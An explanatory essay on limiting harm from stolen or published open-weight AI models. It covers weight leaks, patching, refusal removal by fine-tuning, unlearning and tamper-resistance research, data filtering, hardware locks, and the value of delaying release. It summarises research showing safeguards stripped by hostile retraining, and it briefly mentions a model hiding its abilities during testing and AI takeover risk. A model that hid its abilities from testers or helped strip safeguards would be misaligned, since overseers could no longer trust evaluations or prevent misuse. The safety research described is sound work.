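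A developer can still end the incident while it controls every copy of the weights, including those held by cloud companies that work for it. It can list the machines that hold them, withdraw the model and delete the files, or keep one copy under guard for study. It can quickly lose this control once it shares the weights with outsiders, even trusted ones. If 500 researchers each have a 99.9% chance of keeping a model private, and act independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one leaks it. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers.

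A developer may also wrongly believe that it has the only copies. Fireworks AI began telling customers about the first of its two intrusions on 7 October 2026, as 林 reports, but did not disclose until 9 November that the intruders had reached unfinished models. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's notices, the first public bulletin on 9 October confirmed only access to secrets, such as passwords and access keys. For a month, a customer could reasonably have believed that it still had sole control of its model. In November, Fireworks warned that its continuing investigation might find more.

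The company's statement, quoted by Claims Journal, is too vague for customers to judge how worried to be. The company said the October breach "impacted" the incomplete models, which could mean that the intruders copied them or only that they could have. "Incomplete" could describe a snapshot taken halfway through fine-tuning, which will usually run, perhaps nearly as well as the finished model, or half of a file, which usually will not run at all.

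The thieves may have wanted access to hosted models rather than the weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to what Google's investigators call LLMjacking, in which criminals steal such access and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reports that fraudulent charges in these attacks have passed $100,000 in a day. Revoking the stolen credentials ends the resale, because it depends on the provider's servers, but the criminals can still use any model they have already copied.

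The software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, is a useful example of how to think about a stolen copy, although its data was chat transcripts, not weights. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), it deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks told it that the intruders might already have reached customer data. Notion did not suggest that its deletion had solved the problem, and advised the affected customers to treat that data as exposed and replace any passwords they had pasted into the chats.

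On its *Data Security* page, Fireworks AI promises that customers can have stored data permanently deleted "with auditable confirmation". It can promise this for machines that it controls and an auditor can inspect. Nobody can promise the same for stolen weights, because even if the thief deleted the file on camera or handed over the disk, there could be a second copy elsewhere.

When only one or a few thieves hold the weights, the developer still has some options, but each depends on knowing something about the thieves. If police can identify them and reach their equipment, they may be able to seize every copy at once. With three thieves and an independent 90% chance of recovering everything from each, the chance of recovering every copy is 73%, far higher than if a thousand strangers held the weights. But 90% is too high an estimate for thieves in a country that will not cooperate, and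 a single sale before the raid would leave a copy elsewhere.

A developer can negotiate with thieves even when the police cannot reach them, but it can get only a promise to delete the weights. A criminal group may want to be known for keeping its word, since future victims will otherwise refuse to pay. But it can also take the money and secretly sell the file, because the developer may never learn where a later copy came from. Paying would make most sense to gain time, for example while likely targets fix a weakness that the model can exploit. The developer should not assume afterwards that the weights have been recovered.

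Deterrence does not require deletion. A company that has stolen a rival's model may leave it unused if it fears prosecution or the loss of its customers. A government may keep a stolen model secret because its advantage disappears once everyone else has the file. Holders like these could keep the weights for years without publishing them. The developer's realistic aim is to give them reasons not to misuse or share the file, which is closer to containment than to eradication. Deterrence would work badly against an anonymous group that wants attention or quick money.

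Once the weights are public, these options become much less effective. Police can still prosecute someone who uses the model in a crime, and platforms can still remove the copies they host, but there is no longer a short list of people to raid, pay or threaten. The weights can become public in an afternoon, and the developer may not notice if they are first shared in a private chat group. A developer that knows of even one thief should therefore start warning the people whom the model puts at risk while the police are still looking for the disk, rather than wait for a public link.

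## Whether a released model can be patched or disabled

A developer that cannot delete the copies of a dangerous model might still hope to make them harmless. It can publish a corrected model, much as software companies send out patches for programs they cannot recall from customers' computers. It can also build protections into the weights before losing control of them, so that a copy refuses harmful requests, lacks dangerous knowledge or needs a key to run.

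### Who installs the patch

A software patch mostly protects the person who installs it. People have a reason to install a fix for their web browser, because ignoring it leaves their own computers exposed. If the fault in a model is that it helps criminals, the people who most need to install the correction are the criminals, who will keep the old file because the correction would remove what they wanted.

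Patches work better against faults that hurt a model's own users. A company whose coding model writes insecure programs would want a better version. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that a few open models may underlie a large share of applications, so one flaw could appear in many products. A correction reaches those products only if their makers adopt it.

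Even makers who are willing to switch to the new version may be slow to do it. If they have fine-tuned the old version on their own data, they probably have to repeat that work on the new one and test the result. Some makers will never switch. People still download the original LLaMA, although Meta has replaced it several times.

### Refusals and unlearning

Most developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals during training. This doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) lowered gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on ordinary tests.

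Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing, and counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Tampering raised every model's score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in preliminary tests one with 32 billion reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. Harmless further training also weakened refusals, so a company may remove a safeguard unintentionally.

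Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a body of knowledge. For instance, the training can scramble the model's internal response to texts about dangerous viruses while keeping its response to other texts steady. If this worked, an attacker would have nothing left to uncover. However, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a finding that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does, and that a little further training brings it back.

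*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the quick recovery to the fact that most methods change the largest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily reverses. A method that also alters the smaller patterns left models with markedly lower scores on a cybersecurity test after an attack. Outside testers have overturned several such results, so relying on this one would be premature.

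### Training a model to resist change

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard from weights one holds. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines it for attacks that retrain the model. Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples. Let *L*(*t*) be the model's expected error on the attacker's material after *t* steps, and let *ε* be an error low enough to satisfy the attacker. For an attack procedure *A*, resistance is then

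τ(*A*) = the smallest *t* for which *L*(*t*) ≤ *ε*,

or infinity if the attack never gets there.

Attackers choose *A*, and they will use whichever procedure works fastest, so the resistance that matters is the smallest τ over all the attacks available to them. The developer can measure τ only for the attacks it has thought of, and testing a new attack can lower its estimate but not raise it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to raise this number directly. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard. It repeatedly simulates an attack, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and changes the original weights so that the next attack will do less. At the same time it penalises changes that damage ordinary abilities. Training minimises

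λ₁ × (average failure of the safeguard after simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability),

where the developer sets the two weightings, λ₁ and λ₂, to balance safety against usefulness. The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including many that the model had not met in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. This was a striking claim at the time, because a handful of steps could undo ordinary safeguards.

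Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests on TAR and on an earlier defence called RepNoise. For TAR, they used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, with only chance differences between runs. TAR's reported figures fell within the range they found, but the most successful run of each attack raised the model's score above 60%, close to its score before protection. RepNoise also failed in some repeated runs.

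An attacker needs only one successful run, so an average is the wrong measure of safety. Qi and colleagues also found that the first version of TAR scored above 45% when they changed the format of the questions without retraining it, so it had kept more knowledge than the original test showed. TAR's developers then released a second version that fixed this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

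Hossain and colleagues later tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models. None withstood the full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harm score of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Some defences did much better against a weakened attack, and one cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help against careless users or attackers with little data. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

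Qi and colleagues compare this kind of claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. The comparison is good, but the rating is more useful for a safe because a guard may arrive within 15 minutes, while nobody will interrupt a person retraining a model at home. If the first attempt ruins the model, they can start again with a fresh copy.

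An attacker also has to remove a model's safeguards only once. Tse and colleagues note that the attacker can then share the altered version. If removal costs $10,000 and a thousand people use the result, the cost is $10 per person. Tamper resistance protects much better against a thief who keeps the weights private than against a community that shares its altered models.

### Leaving dangerous material out

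A model may resist retraining better if it never learned the dangerous material. The developer can remove that material before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to another model, which judged whether each one was actually dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

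The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the biology in question and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. Harmless further training did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly weakened one of the defences added after pretraining.

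This is the best result so far for a safeguard inside the weights, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to 10,000 steps, so the cost may be somewhat higher. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it. Collecting and preparing that data could be the hardest part for a novice, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

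Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering harmed performance on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others, and the gap was wider for larger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

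Those are small models, and the cost of undoing a filter depends on both the number of steps and the price of each. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes this point, and its author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost grows with size. Maiwald and colleagues' results imply a cost of roughly $15, at the same prices, for a model with 650 million parameters, so the cost rose about as fast as the number of parameters between the two largest sizes. If that continued up to a trillion parameters, undoing a filter would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This extrapolates more than 300-fold from one kind of protein model, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even at ten times that cost, a government or a successful ransomware group could afford it.

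Developers can also go beyond filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to push a model away from the subject while it was still learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The table shows how much medical text their largest models, with about a billion parameters, needed before they predicted medical writing as well as an unfiltered model:

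| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Removing individual words | 0.23 |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the model's training text, and one modern chip could process them in roughly a minute. The method is promising mainly because the multiplier grew with model size. It could become a real obstacle if it keeps growing in models a thousand times larger, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

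Filtering has another limit, which would remain even if models fully resisted retraining. A model can still use supplied text about a subject it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. One of the later-stage defences made them worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences the researchers tested withstood both further training and supplied text.

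This may matter less than it appears to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. But Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and a model trained on the subject would probably also search better than one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues know of no tests of this in large models. Filtering may therefore still reduce what a novice can do with a model and a search engine, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

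Filtering training data probably won't work for every danger. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for simple tendencies such as rudeness. It is especially difficult to apply to computer security, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a network also helps someone defend it. A partial filter may also achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

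### Weights that need a key

All these safeguards try to change what a copied model will do. A developer could instead make the copy useless without the developer's cooperation, which would be the nearest thing to cancelling a stolen password.

The simplest way to keep a copied model from working is to encrypt the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format for closed-weight models in which someone who copies the whole file still cannot load it properly without the key. The lock can also be part of the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the developer stores certain weights separately as a key, and the model does little better than random guessing without them. *LLA* (2025) ties the model to chips with a built-in locking component, so in principle the developer could publish all the parameters and still control who gets good answers.

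Encryption protects model weights while they are stored or sent, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and the attacker may own that chip. Some chips therefore decrypt weights only inside a sealed area that the developer can check remotely. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor to offer this. But *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to such a chip may still be able to read the unencrypted weights from its memory. An attacker who did this once could then share an unencrypted copy.

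A model can also be permanently locked into hardware. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, the company Taalas builds a single model into the circuits of a chip. The chip's owner cannot send the model to someone else as a file, which would slow copying a great deal. The developer also could not switch the model off remotely unless the chip had a separate control built in.

A more complete solution would use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could publish an encrypted model but keep sole ability to encrypt questions for it. Users would have the file but need the developer to encrypt every question, and the developer could stop doing so at any time. Existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model is more than a thousand times too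 big.

If a user has a permanent key and runs a locked model offline, the developer cannot revoke access. Keys would have to expire, or the model would have to require regular authorization, and the developer would have to refuse it at the right moment. A model that depends on its developer in this way loses much of what people value in open weights, and Casper and colleagues do not count such releases as open-weight in the usual sense. They see hardware locks as useful in niche cases at best. Locks seem more promising for protecting private weights against theft, where the developer wants control anyway and the thief may get only the encrypted file.

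### OpenAI's worst-case test

If a model's safeguards can be removed, it makes sense to test the model without them before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a worst-case assessment of open-weight models has to consider what they can do after malicious fine-tuning. The gpt-oss study is the best-known example of such a test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release.

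Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, data on dangerous subjects and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training tools to train one version of gpt-oss-120b on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles like those used in competitions. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

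In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a browser and about the same as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The hacking results were weaker. Extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model has to combine many steps into a whole attack, every model failed every time unless the testers gave hints. Failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up on good ideas, and more hacking practice did little to fix them.

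OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. The researchers modified only gpt-oss and tested competing models as released. This uneven comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, so the bias does not undermine the decision.

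The more serious worry, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that a better attacker could have got more harmful capability out of gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try giving the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. The study supports releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, but it would be weak evidence for releasing a stronger model today. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of protections for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

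### Why an unchanged file can become more dangerous

A downloaded model's weights stay the same, but people can learn to do more with them. Someone may connect the model to a search engine, give it better software for using a computer, organise several copies into a team, or find better data to train it on. In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss's biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between a model's advertised abilities and what people could get it to do, and say this gap is poorly understood for open-weight models.

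Cheaper computing has a similar effect, because it allows more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. If the price per attempt halves, the same budget buys two hundred attempts, and the chance rises to 87% without any change to the weights.

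Calculations that treat repeated attempts as independent overstate an attacker's chances, because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the attacker has to recognise a success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They suggest that a well-funded group could afford this when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

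There are also limits to how capable anyone can make a given model. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. If a model cannot plan a long task, a better web browser may not help much. Danger also depends on the targets, so a model that finds one kind of software flaw becomes less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws. A released model therefore won't necessarily become more dangerous each year, but its developer shouldn't treat pre-release test results as permanent. The developer could repeat the tests whenever tools improve noticeably. Although it couldn't withdraw the weights after a bad result, it could warn the people at risk before attackers made the same discovery.

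### What can wait until after release

Very little can be done to patch or disable a model after its weights are released. Refusal training, unlearning, tamper-resistant training and data filtering must all be finished before release, and filtering has to begin before pretraining, perhaps months before anyone knows how capable the model will be. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability just before release can still keep the weights private, but it cannot filter the data without training the model again. A lock can be used after release only if the developer built it in beforehand and no unlocked copy is in circulation. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, treats data filtering and an audit with full access to the model as the two most important measures. The audit includes tests of what the model can do after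 hostile fine-tuning. Both measures bear on whether to release the model at all.

The Institute's researchers think that a developer can slow the spread of a released model by no longer offering the file, and can make the dangerous version obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. The replacement should work fairly well on ordinary users, who want the best model. Someone misusing the old model will switch only if the new one is more useful for their intended crime, in which case the developer has made the problem worse.

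## Decisions and protections before the weights leave

An organisation with good backups can accept some risk of ransomware because it can usually undo most of the damage. A developer about to publish weights cannot rely on recovery in this way, so prevention is worth more. Suppose a safety test would lower the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, and the incident would do 15 units of harm with recovery or 150 without it. The test would prevent 0.75 units of expected harm with recovery and 7.5 without it, which would justify spending ten times as much on the test.

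Effort should move from what NIST's 2012 guide calls recovery to what it calls preparation. For model weights, preparation consists mostly of deciding whether, when and how to release them, and protecting them from theft until then. It also includes building in whatever safeguards will last after release.

### What it is worth to wait

In economics, quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 by considering whether to develop a piece of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Developers can wait a year and still build a reservoir, but they cannot restore the old valley after flooding it. So even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should sometimes postpone a project whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs, if better information is on the way.

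Releasing weights has the same structure. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release.

Suppose a model would bring society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing its weights leads to 150 of harm in the second period. Between the periods, everyone learns whether it is dangerous.

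| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait, and publish only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

A developer that saw release as a now-or-never choice would compare 5 from publishing with 0 from not publishing, and publish. It would overlook the 9 it could get by waiting. All of that 9 is quasi-option value, because waiting would be worth nothing if no information were coming. Publishing in the second period would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a developer that had waited would do best never to publish.

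Waiting is not always right, though. If the harm is 100 instead of 150, publishing now is worth 10, which is better than waiting. The two choices are equal when the harm is 110, because waiting then avoids 11 of expected harm and gives up 11 of expected benefit (10 in the first period and a 10% chance of another 10 in the second). If the harm is below 110, waiting gives up more expected benefit than the expected harm it avoids.

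Hosting does best in both cases, but the example overstates its advantage by assuming that a hosted model is as useful as an open one and that the provider can prevent all the harm. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Hosting first can still be the better choice when a hosted model is much less useful than an open one. If hosting brings only a fraction *f* of the benefit, and the developer publishes the weights in the second period if the model proves safe, the plan is worth 10*f* + 9. Even when the harm is only 100, this beats publishing at once as long as *f* is more than a tenth.

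These calculations are for society as a whole. A developer that gains customers and prestige from a release, and pays for none of the harm, would get a different answer from the same table. That is a good reason for someone else to check its decision.

### When only release reveals the danger

In the example, the truth comes out without anyone looking for it, but often it doesn't. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that people discovered that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, could generate child sexual abuse material only after its release. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate. If the developer had delayed the release for a year without examining the model, nobody would have learned of the problem in that time.

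If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value disappears, and publishing now is worth 5 while waiting is worth 0. Most real cases probably fall in between, because the developer can use the time to test the model. Suppose its tests catch a dangerous model with probability *q* and never flag a safe one. Waiting, and then publishing if the tests find nothing, is worth 14*q* − 5. This is more than 5, the value of publishing now, only if *q* is greater than about 71%. A developer with poor tests therefore gains less from a delay than the simple example suggests, and may do worse than by publishing at once.

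This gives some support to the idea of learning by releasing. The developer can use what it learns to warn people and make a better decision about its next model, but it cannot withdraw the weights it has already published. If it wants to learn from a release, it has reason to start with a weaker model, whose failures would do less harm, or to host the strong one and watch what happens. With the same *q* for what hosting and testing together reveal, hosting for one period before publishing is worth 5 + 14*q*, which is never less than publishing at once.

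Hosting a model reveals some faults much better than others. OpenAI's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. But customers of a hosted service usually cannot retrain the model freely, so the provider sees little of what someone could do after removing the safeguards. To find out, the provider has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or give outside testers secure access to the weights. Neither method will find everything that thousands of users would, so a release will always carry some risk that no amount of waiting would have uncovered.

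### The case for publishing

So far, the sums have charged the release with all the harm that people do with the model. Some of that harm would have happened anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for looking at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, summarises their method in six steps. Applied to fraudulent email, they might look like this:

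1. Specify the threat. Criminals use an open model to write messages that trick people into transferring money.
2. Establish how much of this fraud there is without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.
4. Gather evidence of how much fraud the open model would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the additional fraud.
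6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The method can show that a model adds little risk even if it performs alarmingly in a demonstration. For example, if criminals already write convincing messages and fail mostly because banks stop the payments, a model that writes better messages may add little harm.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research in 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, which does not mean that the risk is low. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. A year later, OpenAI made a serious attempt at the fourth step by comparing a hostile version of gpt-oss with models already available. Tse and colleagues reported in November 2026 that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this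 kind.

The benefits of publishing should also be judged by how much an open model adds to a hosted one. Kapoor and colleagues name innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. Some of these are hard to get any other way. Tse and colleagues observe that outsiders with the weights can check whether a developer's claims match the model's behaviour, and that some research into how models work internally requires the weights. A clinic can keep patient data on its own premises or work without a reliable internet connection. Speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can adapt the model themselves. Defenders can also run it during an attack, as Hugging Face did. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. They probably do for the great majority of models,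 and a six-month delay in publishing postpones these benefits as well.

Another argument for publishing is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever one developer decides. Observers have speculated since January 2025 that China's government would eventually force its AI companies to close their models (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but the companies kept releasing open ones. Estimates cited by Casper and colleagues suggest that the best open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If so, an ability that one company holds back today may be public within a year.

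In the earlier example, let *r* be the probability that somebody else publishes an equivalent model in the second period regardless of what the developer does. If that happens, the developer's choice affects only the first period. Publishing now is then worth 5 + 5*r* and waiting is worth 9 − 9*r*, so publishing is better once *r* exceeds about 29%. That threshold is not high, so the argument that a model will spread anyway is a serious objection to withholding it from everyone. It is a poor objection to hosting the model for a while first, which is worth 19 − 9*r*, at least as much as publishing at every value of *r*.

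The value of *r* also depends partly on what developers do. If each publishes because it expects the others to, they will all be right. A developer that waits, finds a danger and tells its rivals could lower *r* in the case where lowering it matters. Even if a rival publishes six months later, the delay is useful provided that the people the model puts at risk know about it and prepare.

### Small risks that add up

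Marginal risk depends heavily on the point of comparison. Suppose each new open model makes a certain catastrophe 5% more likely than with the previous one. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the catastrophe is about 2.7 times as likely as at the start.

Comparing each model with what people could do at some fixed date would reveal this growth. It would also be unfair to the twentieth developer, which would be blamed for the whole increase although it could have prevented only the last part. A developer needs the marginal figure to judge what difference its own release will make, while a government needs the total to decide how much risk to tolerate. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated capabilities of past releases have changed the appropriate threshold for the next one. This is sensible,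 but a single company can do little about a total that all its competitors add to.

### One attempt to weigh both sides

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives numerical estimates for both sides of the decision to publish the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that publishing the weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with only hosting such models with good safeguards.

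Most of this figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt assumed that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it depends on how many terrorists are both interested in such weapons and at least slightly competent.

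He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, which put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of public weights, beyond those of a hosted version, were that large. On these figures alone, release would be harmful. He still concluded that it probably did more good than harm, because he was more worried that highly capable AI systems would escape human control and take over, and open models could reduce this danger. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, from takeover and other causes. Open models could help by letting more researchers outside the big companies work on safety, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

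If those figures are right, the expected toll is a fifth of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, and a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000. But raising the toll by the same amount would double the harm, and Greenblatt acknowledged that open models could help outsiders advance AI's general capabilities, which he thought was probably bad. His conclusion depends mainly on whether open release raises or lowers the toll, which nobody has measured.

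Some readers disputed the direction. One found little sign that safety researchers were using the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones, which suggests that developers could preserve most of the research benefit by opening only their small models. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would increasingly use larger ones. Another reader feared that a developer might publish a dangerous model that had hidden its abilities during testing. Greenblatt conceded that the research benefit would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models.

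He did not recommend release, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He advised people mainly worried about loss of control to press companies to test their models properly and keep their safety promises, rather than campaign against open models at this level. He wanted developers of such models at least to remove virology from the training data, and guessed that this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

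Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He was slightly less confident that the same was true of models that could accelerate research into new bioweapons. Models have advanced a great deal since 2025, so these conditions are now more useful than his verdict on that year's models.

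### How developers decide now

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model poses broadly acceptable risks even after outsiders remove its safeguards, and the developer can publish its weights with normal documentation. For a yellow-zone model, the developer restricts access or releases it in stages, for instance by admitting approved researchers first or by hosting the model while deciding whether to release the weights. A red-zone model crosses a threshold for unacceptable risk, for example in biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends its release.

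Tse and colleagues choose a model's zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in three years if defences improve. They offer no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful developers could easily put the same model in different zones.

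Yellow-zone models are difficult because a provider can no longer check customers and requests once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only responses left in the framework are measures taken by the rest of society.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its hosted service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is roughly the "host first" plan from the example. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents the release as a good illustration, so that judgment is not fully independent. A staged release preserves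 the option to withhold the weights only if the developer would stop after a bad result. If it has already promised to publish them on a certain date, the early stages give its partners some warning but have little quasi-option value.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed Chinese-language news report, DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights but sorts each model into one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

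| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the model comes to unacceptable outcomes; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without external safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by its ethics committee |
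| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same kind of analysis, which must find a safety margin that DeepSeek records internally |

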